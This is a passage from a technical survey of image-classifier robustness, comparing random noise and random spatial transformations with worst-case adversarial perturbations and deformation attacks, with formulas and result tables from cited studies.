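For an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 2.33σ away, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, or about 55σ when d = 3,072. With σ = 0.1, the typical length is 5.54 and the nearest error is at distance 0.23, about 24 times closer. In three dimensions, the typical length would be 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

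For a curved boundary, the formula no longer bounds the distance from the original image to the nearest error. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 57σ of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1% of noisy copies fall outside this ball, so the formula gives a distance of 2.33σ, but the nearest error is 57σ from the original image. For every classifier, though, at least half of the noisy copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. In the example, a typical noisy copy is about 1.6σ from the nearest error.

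The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all error regions that contain a given share μ of the noisy copies, a region on one side of a flat boundary gains the least when it expands by a fixed distance in every direction. Expanding that region by σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) brings its share up to one half, so any other region with the same initial share reaches one half at that distance or sooner. A flat boundary therefore gives the noisy copies the largest possible median distance to an error.

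Ford and colleagues tested the formula's predictions on trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the σ that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest misclassified input. Most images lay close to the flat-boundary prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was also an exception, because it had become more robust to small perturbations but not to noise.

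Single images can also depart from the formula because it considers one rival label at a time. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a picture of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts an error with this label at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at the label found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any label found a much closer error, at distance 0.024, with the label "indri", a kind of lemur.

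The formula also gives how accurate a classifier must be on noisy images to keep errors a given distance away. For the typical noisy CIFAR-10 image to be at least a tenth of the noise's length from the nearest error, a classifier could misclassify at most about 15 in a billion noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noise with σ = 0.15, and it still misclassified 22.5% of noisy test images.

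Robey derives a similar result for noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε. If a classifier may be wrong on a fraction ρ of the ball, a flat decision boundary can be as close to the input as about (ε/√d)Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ), whereas worst-case robustness requires it to be at least ε away. With ε = 0.5, ρ = 1% and d = 3,072, the required distance falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. In the classification problem Robey analyses, the accuracy a classifier must give up to meet the weaker requirement shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, but the accuracy it must give up for worst-case robustness does not shrink as d grows.

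### Two thousand random draws per image

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether random sampling could reveal adversarial errors they already knew existed. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs into pairs of classes and trained a separate network for each pair. They also used two ready-made ImageNet classifiers.

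For each correctly classified image, they calculated the gradient once and tried 256 step lengths along it, up to an ℓ2 norm of 5, keeping the shortest step that caused an error. If they found such a step, they tried 2,000 random perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of that step's length. An image counted as exposed if any of these caused an error. The table gives results on test images, and the first three rows are medians over a selection of class pairs.

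| Images | d | Images with an adversarial error | Exposed at 2 times the attack's length | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

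The shares in the last three columns are out of the images with a known adversarial error. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 random samples per image from a ball five times the size of the attack produced no error in more than 97% of these images. On ImageNet, even noise from a ball ten times the size of the attack seldom produced an error.

Sutton and colleagues also proved a bound for flat boundaries. If D is the radius of the ball, a single draw crosses the boundary with a probability of at most

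½(1 − r²/D²)^(d/2).

For CIFAR-10 and D = 10r this is about one in ten million, so 2,000 draws should expose at most 0.02% of images. The experiment exposed about 41%, probably partly because a single gradient direction does not give the shortest attack, so the recorded length overstates r. If the true distance were 0.6 times the recorded one, 2,000 draws would have a roughly even chance of finding an error. Curvature must matter too, because the experiment exposed only 57% of Fashion MNIST images at ten times the attack's length, where a flat boundary would lead to about 99%. The flat model correctly predicts that random tests miss most nearby errors, but its estimates of the exact share are unreliable.

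Random noise can fail to reveal these errors only if the image is some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues show this with two classes that each fill half of a ball of radius 1 and meet at a flat face. In high dimensions, nearly all the points in each half lie within a few multiples of 1/√d of that face. The component of the noise perpendicular to the face shrinks at the same rate, so the error rate does not fall as d grows, and stays at about a quarter for noise of length 1. If a gap of fixed width separates the two halves, the noise component eventually becomes smaller than the gap, and the error rate falls exponentially with d. A modest margin between the data and the boundary can therefore make a network look safe under random noise even though an attacker can still cross it.

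### Does high dimension make nearby errors inevitable?

Some theorems arrive at a distance of order 1/√d without assuming anything about the shape of the boundary. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider data on a sphere of radius 1 and any classifier that gives a certain label to at most half of the sphere. A random point from that class is either misclassified already or within ε of an error, with a probability of at least

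1 − 0.63V exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

V is the class's highest density divided by the density of a uniform distribution over the sphere. With d = 3,072 and V = 1, nearly 99% of points in the class are misclassified or within 0.05 of a misclassified point. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

If real images of a class occupy only a tiny part of the input space, V is enormous and the bound falls below zero. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that this happens with real images. They fitted a box around the images of each class and wrote its volume as exp(−λd). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. These estimates rely on heavily augmented data because the original classes had too few images to fill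 out a box. Even at λ = 0.80, a version of the theorem for pixel values between 0 and 1 gives no information about perturbations that change each value by less than about 0.5 on average, while successful attacks typically changed values by 0.01 or less.

So the theorem does not make adversarial examples inevitable for real images, but attacks became easier at higher resolution. For one classifier of the seed photographs, the mean squared change needed to fool 90% of images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. The number of pixel values rose 39-fold, so the length of the perturbation still roughly doubled. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the data or the design of the networks. Shafahi and colleagues had argued that the distribution of the data matters more than dimension.

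### Why smooth deformations do not follow the √(d/m) law

A smooth deformation shifts each point of an image. If the shifts are small, each pixel value changes by roughly the shift times the local slope in brightness, so pixels on an edge change a lot and pixels in a clear sky hardly change. Deformations built from m smooth patterns of displacement therefore change the image along about m directions in input space, but this m may not be the right value to use in √(d/m).

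The law applies only when the directions are random relative to the boundary. Deformation directions are not random in this sense, because they depend on the edges in the image, and the network learned its boundary from images with similar edges in slightly different places. Let a be the squared length of the unit normal's projection onto the subspace of deformations. For a flat boundary, the worst perturbation in the subspace then needs length r/√a to cross the boundary, and a typical one needs length about r√(m/a). In a random subspace, a is close to m/d, which gives the two earlier results, r√(d/m) and r√d. For deformations, a can be anything from 0 to 1.

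Take a CIFAR-10 image and m = 30.

| Squared projection, a | Worst perturbation in the subspace | Typical perturbation in the subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (network very sensitive to deformations) | 2r | 11r |
| 0.01 (as in a random subspace) | 10r | 55r |
| 0.0001 (network nearly ignores deformations) | 100r | 548r |

The dimensions d and m are the same in every row, so they cannot determine the answer, which requires a measurement on the trained network. For a linear score, the squared response to typical deformations is ad/m times the squared response to random noise of equal length. The relative stability index R_f of Petrini and colleagues measures the corresponding ratio for a deep network.

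*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) gives direct evidence that the choice of subspace matters. It measured the distance to the boundary in subspaces of different spatial frequencies, from broad patches of light and dark to fine grain. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close along low frequencies and far along high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even. The √(d/m) law depends only on a subspace's dimension, so it cannot account for a difference between low and high frequencies.

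However, the law does not necessarily fail when a subspace is structured. Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, with d/m = 228. The law predicts a perturbation about 15 times as long as the unrestricted one, and they found a combination of the words that changed the label without visibly changing the picture. They suggest that the law holds approximately if a structured subspace has statistics close to those of a random one. Randomly scattered words may meet that condition, but deformations that follow an image's own edges are much less likely to.

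Deformations that change pixel values a lot raise another difficulty, because they don't move the image in a straight line through input space. At CIFAR-10 size, shifting the striped image from the first section by one pixel moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 55, roughly the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. A flat boundary near the original image is weak evidence of what the network does that far away.

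## How do the worst and the average spatial transformation compare?

A spatial transformation moves the parts of an image without changing their colours. A rotation combined with a shift has only three parameters, the angle and two distances, so researchers can come close to the true worst case by trying a grid of values, which they can't do for thousands of separate pixel values. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 92.62% accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues found that a random rotation and shift reduced accuracy to 60.93%, and that the worst one on their grid reduced it to 2.80%. Even the typical transformation is much more harmful than the uniform pixel noise of the first section, which at the usual limit changed less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 network's correct answers.

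### The smallest transformation that changes the label

Early work on spatial robustness measured how far one has to transform an image before the classifier changes its label. Degrees and pixels have no common unit, so Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, measured transformations by how much they change the image. The plain ℓ2 distance between the original and the transformed image is a poor measure. Once an object no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further or turning it round leaves that distance the same. They therefore added up the small ℓ2 changes along the shortest path of gradually transformed images, which is called the geodesic distance. An image's score is

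minimum of d(x, x_τ) / ‖x‖₂ over all transformations τ with h(x_τ) ≠ h(x),

where x_τ is the transformed image and d is the geodesic distance. A higher score means that the classifier tolerates larger transformations.

Manitest finds this minimum by laying a grid over the parameters, with steps of half a pixel, 9° and 0.1 in scale. It checks the grid points in order of distance from the original image and stops at the first one where the label changes. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to spatial robustness. On MNIST, a convolutional network and a classifier based on fixed wavelet filters had almost the same test error, 0.7% and 0.8%, but their average scores for shifts were 1.7 and 2.1. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a network lowered its error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised its score sharply.

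The computation Manitest needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaced the grid with a gradient search called ManiFool, which also looks for the smallest geodesic distance. At each step, ManiFool calculates which pixel changes would bring the image closer to the decision boundary and keeps only the part that a small transformation can produce. It applies that transformation and repeats until the label changes. For combinations of shift, rotation and scaling on MNIST, ManiFool's average score was 1.26, compared with 1.25 for Manitest, and it took 3.1 seconds per image instead of 29.5. For shifts alone, its score was 9% too high.

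Kanbak and colleagues also measured a typical case, the geodesic distance at which random transformations change the label half the time. Among the several ImageNet networks they compared, deeper networks of the same family did better on both the worst-case and the typical measure. The two measures were correlated but did not give identical rankings. For example, two of the ResNets did better relative to the older VGG networks on random transformations than on worst-case ones.

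### Random draws, gradients and a grid of 775 transformations

A minimum distance does not give the accuracy within a fixed limit, which is what Engstrom and colleagues measured. They allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image in each direction. That is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet images 299 pixels wide. They tested each network in four ways:

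- One random transformation, drawn uniformly from the allowed range.
- Worst-of-10, the most harmful of ten random transformations.
- A gradient search of 200 steps over the angle and the two shifts, from a random start.
- A grid search over 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 combinations in all.

The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
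|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Grid search | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Rotations in the grid are 2° apart, and shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on CIFAR-10 and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. A network can still fail between grid points, so grid accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The bound is looser on ImageNet because the shifts are farther apart.

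Ten random spatial transformations are a surprisingly strong attack. They caused 81% of the grid search's accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 and 63% on ImageNet. Random pixel noise is a much weaker attack, as Sutton and colleagues showed with 2,000 draws per image. The number of dimensions probably explains much of the difference. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all random directions run almost parallel to the decision boundary. This effect is small with only three parameters, so harmful transformations can fill a sizeable share of the range.

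Rotations lowered accuracy more than shifts did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 24.71% under the worst rotation alone and to 66.17% under the worst shift alone. It fell to 2.80% over the full grid, which combines the two, so many images withstood each separately but failed under the combination.

Rotating or shifting an image can push part of it out of the frame and remove information the network may need, but this cropping accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas, where nothing is lost, and trained new networks on them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was then 70.23% on random transformations and 6.55% on the worst transformation in the grid.

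### Failures concentrate on some images

The worst-of-10 result reveals something about single images that random accuracy hides. Suppose that every CIFAR-10 image failed on the same share of transformations, 39.07%. By the repeated-draw formula, an image would then pass ten draws with probability

0.6093^10 = 0.7%.

The observed figure is 20.13%, nearly thirty times as high, so some images must fail on many transformations and others on few.

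Some of this unevenness arises simply because the network gets 7.38% of the images wrong before any transformation. But if those images always fail and the remaining failures are spread evenly over the rest, the predicted worst-of-10 accuracy rises only to 1.4%. A simple mixture, in which a fifth of the images almost never fail and the others fail on about half of all draws, fits much better. It gives a random accuracy of about 61% and a worst-of-10 accuracy of about 20%. The real distribution is presumably more gradual, but it must have a similar spread.

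About 20% of the images pass ten random draws, but only 2.80% pass all 775 grid points. Roughly one image in six therefore has failures that are rare enough for ten draws to miss, but that a systematic search finds.

Failures are even more concentrated on ImageNet. If every image had the same failure rate, worst-of-10 accuracy would be 1.0%, or about 12% excluding images that the network already gets wrong. The observed accuracy is 47.83%. Engstrom and colleagues also measured the concentration directly by calculating, for each image, the share of grid points that fooled the network. Most images failed at only a few grid points, but a substantial minority failed at 20% or more.

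### Why gradient search fails on rotations and shifts

PGD is a far stronger attack than random noise when it changes pixel values. When it searched over rotations and shifts of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, it was no better than a single random draw. The CIFAR-10 network had 62.69% accuracy under PGD and 60.93% under one random transformation, and the ImageNet network's accuracy was almost the same under both. On MNIST, PGD lowered accuracy more than one random draw but less than ten. More steps would probably not have helped, since each step covered 1% of a parameter's range and 200 steps could cross the range twice.

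A gradient search can miss the worst transformation because of the shape of the loss. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the sideways shift, they found many low peaks with dips between them. The search climbs a nearby peak and stays there, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. On MNIST, the loss had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction. The angles at which a network misclassified an image often formed separate intervals, with correctly classified angles in between.

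For pixel perturbations, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached nearly the same loss from every random start. A search over 3,072 pixel values that gets stuck in one direction can usually move in another, whereas a search over three parameters soon runs out of directions. Spatial transformations are also large compared with the detail in an image. A rotation of 30° moves a pixel at the edge of a CIFAR-10 image by about eight pixels, which is far enough to move one feature onto another, so the gradient at the starting position contains little information about the loss after the rotation.

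ManiFool also follows gradients over a few parameters, yet on MNIST it came close to the grid-based result. Its task is easier because it looks for the smallest transformation that changes the label, rather than the highest loss anywhere in a wide range. Engstrom and colleagues still question how close it comes to the true minimum.

A developer who tested the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with only the gradient search would conclude that its worst-case accuracy was about 63%, when it is actually below 3%.

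### Training on random and on harmful transformations

Engstrom and colleagues trained further networks to see what closes the gap. Random augmentation applies one random rotation and shift from the allowed range to each training image. Worst-of-10 training draws ten random rotation-and-shift pairs per image, runs the network on all ten results and trains on the one with the highest loss, which takes about six times as long. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already includes random crops, so the researchers also trained networks without crops.

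| Training | CIFAR-10: none | Random | Grid | ImageNet: none | Random | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| Without random crops | 90.34% | 54.64% | 1.86% | 70.81% | 59.09% | 16.52% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Random augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
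| Worst-of-10 training | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

On ImageNet, random augmentation raised accuracy on random transformations by 5.2 points but grid accuracy by only 1.5. A tester who used only random draws would see a clear improvement and miss that the worst case had hardly changed. Accuracy on untransformed images fell by ten points. The augmented network was more accurate on rotated and shifted images than on upright ones, probably because it had seen few exactly upright images in training.

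The two accuracies do not always diverge like this. On CIFAR-10, the same augmentation raised grid accuracy from 2.80% to 58.90%, and on MNIST from 26.02% to 95.79%. Fawzi and Frossard had found a similar effect in a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Training on randomly transformed images raised its Manitest score on MNIST by about half, above that of a convolutional network trained without them.

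Worst-of-10 training did better than random augmentation on all three measures, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet it did not reduce ordinary accuracy, unlike the ℓ∞ adversarial training described earlier. Widening the training range to 40° and 13% of the image changed grid accuracy by less than three points in either direction.

The ManiFool experiments support the idea that harmful transformations are more useful training examples. Kanbak and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for one extra pass over the training images, each transformed to fool the network. Its average score rose from 1.13 to 1.78. With random transformations of similar size it rose to 1.55, and with the original images it fell to 1.10. Fine-tuning on the fooling transformations also made errors on random transformations considerably rarer, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6%.

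Training on ℓ∞ perturbations gave little or no protection against spatial transformations. On CIFAR-10, it raised grid accuracy by about three points but lowered ordinary accuracy by twelve. On MNIST, it lowered grid accuracy from 26.02% to 1.20%. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel attacks with spatial ones, the total loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses, which also suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses.

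Another defence uses the gap between the worst and the typical case. The network classifies several slightly rotated and shifted copies of the input and returns the most common label. If an attacker has found a rare harmful angle, most of the copies will be at other angles. Voting raised the grid accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network from 71.15% to 81.52%, and the best ImageNet result from 52.76% to 56%. However, voting depends on the network classifying most of the copies correctly, and it lowered the grid accuracy of the ordinary MNIST network from 26.02% to 18.80%.

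For shifts, redesigning the network can almost remove the gap between the worst and the average case. Many networks reduce the resolution of their internal images step by step, and fine detail then produces different results depending on where the sampling points fall, an effect called aliasing. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) modifies a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, to filter out this detail before each reduction. Its attention, the operation that combines information from different patches, is also designed to treat shifted images consistently. The table compares the networks on ImageNet.

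| Network | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by a random whole-pixel shift | Accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift | Accuracy under the worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

Each of the last two columns covers a fixed grid of shifts. Adaptive sampling, an earlier remedy, makes the network exactly invariant to whole-pixel shifts, so its worst-case accuracy on them equals its ordinary accuracy, 81.3%. This invariance is not guaranteed for half-pixel shifts, where worst-case accuracy is three points lower. In these tests, pixels that left one side of the image re-entered on the other, which doesn't happen in a real camera. Adaptive sampling also does not specifically address rotations.

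### Attacks that move each pixel separately

A rotation moves all pixels by one rule, but an attack can also give each pixel its own displacement, which takes 2,048 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image instead of three. Gradient searches work very well in this larger space.

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, looked for the smallest displacements that change the label. Let g be a rival label's score minus the correct label's score, which is negative at the start. Moving the sampling point of pixel p by a small displacement τ(p) changes the pixel's value by the local slope in brightness times τ(p). Multiplying that slope by the derivative of g with respect to the pixel value gives D(p), the effect on g of displacing the pixel. If g depended on the displacements in a straight line, the smallest field that raised it to zero, measured by the sum of squared displacements, would be

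τ(p) = −g D(p) / Σ_q |D(q)|²,

where the sum runs over all pixels q. ADef warps the image by this field, recalculates g and D, and repeats until the label changes. On ImageNet, this took about four rounds on average. The displacements are largest along edges, because D is zero wherever the brightness is flat.

ADef fooled two ImageNet networks on 98.94% and 99.78% of the images they had classified correctly. The largest displacement of any pixel in each image averaged about 0.6 pixels, and an attack counted as successful only if this displacement was at most 3 pixels. Even these small movements changed some pixel values substantially, with the largest change in each image averaging about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, about six times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

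Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, minimised a sum of two terms:

adversarial loss + 0.05 × roughness of the displacements.

The adversarial loss is the amount by which the highest competing score exceeds the score of the label the attacker wants, and it is zero once that label has the highest score. The roughness adds up the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, so it is zero when the whole image shifts together and large when neighbours move apart. The attack fooled two CIFAR-10 networks on 99.56% and 98.84% of images. In a test with larger photographs, 93 people saw an original and its altered version side by side for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered version 47.01% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference.

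However, many of these deformations are not smooth like the stretching of a rubber sheet. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an attack of this kind tended to swap pixels within small regions rather than bend whole shapes, whatever the weight on roughness. Alaifari and colleagues showed how much ADef's success depends on such fine movements by smoothing the displacements with Gaussian filters of increasing width.

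| Width of the filter, in pixels | Success rate | Average largest displacement, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.12% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 |

The averages include only successful attacks. Smooth deformations are harder to turn into attacks, but two thirds of the images still had a harmful one within the 3-pixel limit. That limit may be too strict for very smooth deformations, since larger ones can still leave a picture looking natural.

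Evidence is mixed on whether ℓ∞ adversarial training protects against these attacks. Against networks trained on pixel perturbations, the attack of Xiao and colleagues succeeded on 28% to 50% of images, several times as often as most of the pixel attacks it was compared with. But on MNIST, ADef fooled two PGD-trained networks on 6.67% and 20.35% of images, less often than it fooled networks trained on its own deformations (54.16% and 45.07%).

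This seems to contradict the 1.20% accuracy that Engstrom and colleagues measured under grid search on a similar MNIST network, but the two tests differ in range and method. ADef moved no pixel by more than 3 pixels, while a 30° rotation moves pixels at the edge of a digit image by about 7. Engstrom and colleagues also attacked their network by gradient search, which left its accuracy at 81.23% and so missed most of the failures that grid search found. Because ADef also follows gradients, a low success rate for it is weak evidence of robustness to deformations in general.

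### Deformation attacks in 2026

Recent attacks use even fewer parameters to keep the deformation smooth or physically plausible, and they adapt the search accordingly. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) warps radar images of ten types of vehicle by moving nine control points, each of which pulls the surrounding area along with it. The attack therefore optimises only 18 numbers. A single gradient is unreliable with so few, so the attack averages gradients over several warped copies and carries over part of the previous step. It allows the control point over the vehicle to move only a little and the eight in the background to move further.

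Across eight networks, this warping made the network misclassify an average of 78.62% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 72.95% for PGD on pixel values. Adversarial training on PGD perturbations reduced PGD's success rate against one ResNet from 79.13% to 48.33%, but the warp's only from 81.73% to 62.95%, so protection against pixel changes carried over only partly, as in the earlier experiments.

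*When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun et al., 2026) imitates wrinkles in paper or cloth. A few parameters set the strength, number and spacing of the wrinkles, which are placed at random. Instead of gradients, the attack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most harmful settings, combines and alters them, and tries again, up to 350 times per image. On 300 photographs, the attack reduced the accuracy of four versions of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the text that matches it best, from 93–98% to 42–66%. When a chatbot built on one of these versions answered questions about the photographs, the wrinkles reduced its share of correct answers from 68% to 45%.

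| CLIP model | Original photographs | Wrinkles labelled "random" | Wrinkles labelled "best" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 52% | 43% |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 68% | 58% |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 75% | 66% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 53% | 42% |

If the "random" wrinkles come from random settings without any search, the search adds only 9 to 11 points to the damage, and a typical wrinkle is nearly as harmful as an optimised one. This would be partly because the allowed range contains no weak wrinkles. The attack also darkens part of every image by at least 20%, so the loss of accuracy can't be attributed to deformation alone.

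### When does an optimised deformation change the true label?

Like the pixel tests, spatial tests assume that the original label is still correct. This assumption is safe for rotations of up to 30°, since a 6 has to turn much further to become a 9. It is riskier for free deformations, because shape is often what distinguishes two classes. Alaifari and colleagues noticed that some of their deformed digits had acquired features of the new label. In one case, ADef bent the top of a 4 so that it looked more like a 9.

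Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFFS*, turn this problem into a method. Their aim is to help surgeons plan facial feminisation surgery by showing what a patient's skull would look like if it had belonged to a woman. They trained eight networks to tell male from female skulls in three-dimensional scans. Then they ran a deformation attack on six of them at once and kept two for checking. The attack moves a lattice of 32 × 32 × 32 control points and minimises

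shortfall from the target margin + penalty for stretching + penalty for bending.

The shortfall is zero only when every network predicts the target sex by a clear margin, so the attack continues past the decision boundary.

Both held-out networks assigned the target sex to every deformed skull in the test set. When the attack used only one network, this happened in about 71% of cases. Such transfer doesn't prove the true label has changed, since networks also misclassify ordinary adversarial examples made for other networks. The human results are better evidence. Eleven people judged the sex of 40 real and 40 deformed skulls. They correctly judged 81% of the real skulls and assigned the target sex to 63% of the deformed ones.

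People would have mistaken a real skull for the other sex 19% of the time, so the deformation raised that figure by 44 points. A perfect conversion would presumably have raised it by 62 points, to 81%. By this measure, the deformation moved the skulls about 70% of the way to the other sex in people's perception. The deformed skulls were also more ambiguous, and people often changed their answer when they saw the same one again. A standard robustness test would have counted an error for every one of these skulls, although people would have given the same answer as the networks in most cases.

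Several choices in the method make it more likely that the deformation changes the correct label. The two classes differ in shape, and the largest deformations were in the chin, brow and cheekbones, where male and female skulls are known to differ. The penalties rule out fine-grained deformations, and when Friedrich and colleagues removed both the penalties and the lattice, they got a noise-like pattern. A deformation that exploits the quirks of one network is also less likely to fool all six with a margin. A half-pixel displacement that makes one network classify a mountain bike as a goldfish meets none of these conditions, and the original label is surely still right in that case.

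The realism test of Xiao and colleagues doesn't establish whether their attack preserves an image's label, because a picture can look realistic and show something else. To check this, people should be asked which label they would give. Label changes matter more for the worst case than for the typical one. If the allowed set contains a few deformations that truly turn a 4 into a 9, a search for the highest loss on a good classifier will tend to pick those, while a random draw will seldom hit them. The better the classifier, the larger the share of its measured worst-case errors that may be correct answers to a changed image.

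## How are typical smooth deformations generated?

A random rotation requires only a random angle, but a random smooth deformation has to move every point of the image at once, and there are many ways to do that. To measure how networks respond to smooth deformations, Petrini and colleagues chose a distribution with two adjustable parameters. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) explains that they needed a new distribution because many of the transformations in earlier studies had cropped the image or given it statistics very unlike those of the training images.

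### Building a deformation from waves

Let s = (u, v) be a position in the image, with u and v running from 0 to 1. A displacement field τ assigns each position a horizontal displacement τ_u and a vertical one τ_v. The deformed image is

[τx](s) = x(s − τ(s)),

so the new value at s is the old value at s − τ(s). Petrini and colleagues measure the size of the deformation by its gradient:

‖∇τ‖² = ∫ (|∇τ_u|² + |∇τ_v|²) du dv.

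This norm is large when neighbouring points move differently. It is zero for a uniform shift, which distorts nothing.

They also hold the edges of the image still, so that nothing leaves the frame. Any such displacement is a sum of sine waves that vanish at the edges,

τ_u = Σ C_ij sin(iπu) sin(jπv),

where i and j count the half-waves across and down the image. The vertical displacement has the same form, with coefficients D_ij. In terms of the coefficients, the norm is

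‖∇τ‖² = (π²/4) Σ (i² + j²)(C_ij² + D_ij²).

Fine waves add more to the norm than broad waves of the same height. For example, the wave with i = j = 10 adds 100 times as much as the wave with i = j = 1.

To generate a deformation, one draws every C_ij and D_ij independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²), leaving out all waves with i² + j² > c². T is called the temperature, and c is called the cutoff.

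### Why maximum entropy gives these variances

The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out it is. Petrini and colleagues fix the average of ‖∇τ‖² and take the distribution with the highest entropy, which favours no deformation over another of the same norm. The standard solution to this problem is

p(τ) ∝ exp(−λ‖∇τ‖²),

where λ is a constant that sets the average norm. Because the norm is a sum of squares, this exponential is a product of separate factors, one per coefficient:

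exp(−(i² + j²) C_ij² / 2T), with T = 2/(π²λ).

Each factor is a Gaussian with variance T/(i² + j²), so every coefficient contributes the same average amount, π²T/4, to the norm. In physics, this result is called the equipartition theorem, in which temperature sets the average energy of each independent motion.

Multiplying T by four doubles all the displacements but doesn't change the mixture of broad and fine waves, which the cutoff c controls. Without a cutoff, a 32 × 32 image would have 1,024 waves in each direction of displacement. Most of them would be fine, and the fine waves would dominate the norm. A cutoff of c = 3 leaves four waves in each direction, which lowers the average squared norm by a factor of 256 at the same T.

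### Two limits on the temperature

If T is too high, the deformation folds the image over itself. Along a single line, where τ increases faster than s, the point s − τ(s) moves backwards as s moves forwards, and a strip of the picture appears again in mirror image. Petrini and colleagues give a rough condition for avoiding folds, that the average squared gradient be much smaller than 1. For large c, this means

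T ≪ (8/π³)/c².

But one steep place is enough to cause a fold, so they also simulated deformations and measured the steepest place in each. At least half of the sampled deformations have no folds if T is below about 4/(π³c² ln c).

If T is too low, the result depends on how the software fills in values between pixels. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* gives an example with grey levels of 3 and 7 in one row and 5 and 9 in the row below. The interpolated values three quarters of the way along the rows are 6 and 8, and the value halfway between the rows is their average, 7. Other methods give different values, and one that weights nearby pixels by a Gaussian blurs the picture even when τ is zero. Petrini and colleagues therefore require a root-mean-square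 displacement of at least half a pixel, and mostly use one pixel.

### A 32 × 32 image with c = 3

Averaged over the image and over random draws, the squared displacement in pixels is

δ² = (n²T/2) Σ 1/(i² + j²).

With c = 3, the sum has four terms. The table shows what each wave contributes when δ = 1.

| Wave (i, j) | 1/(i² + j²) | Standard deviation of each coefficient, in pixels | Share of δ² |
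|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.99 | 48.8% |
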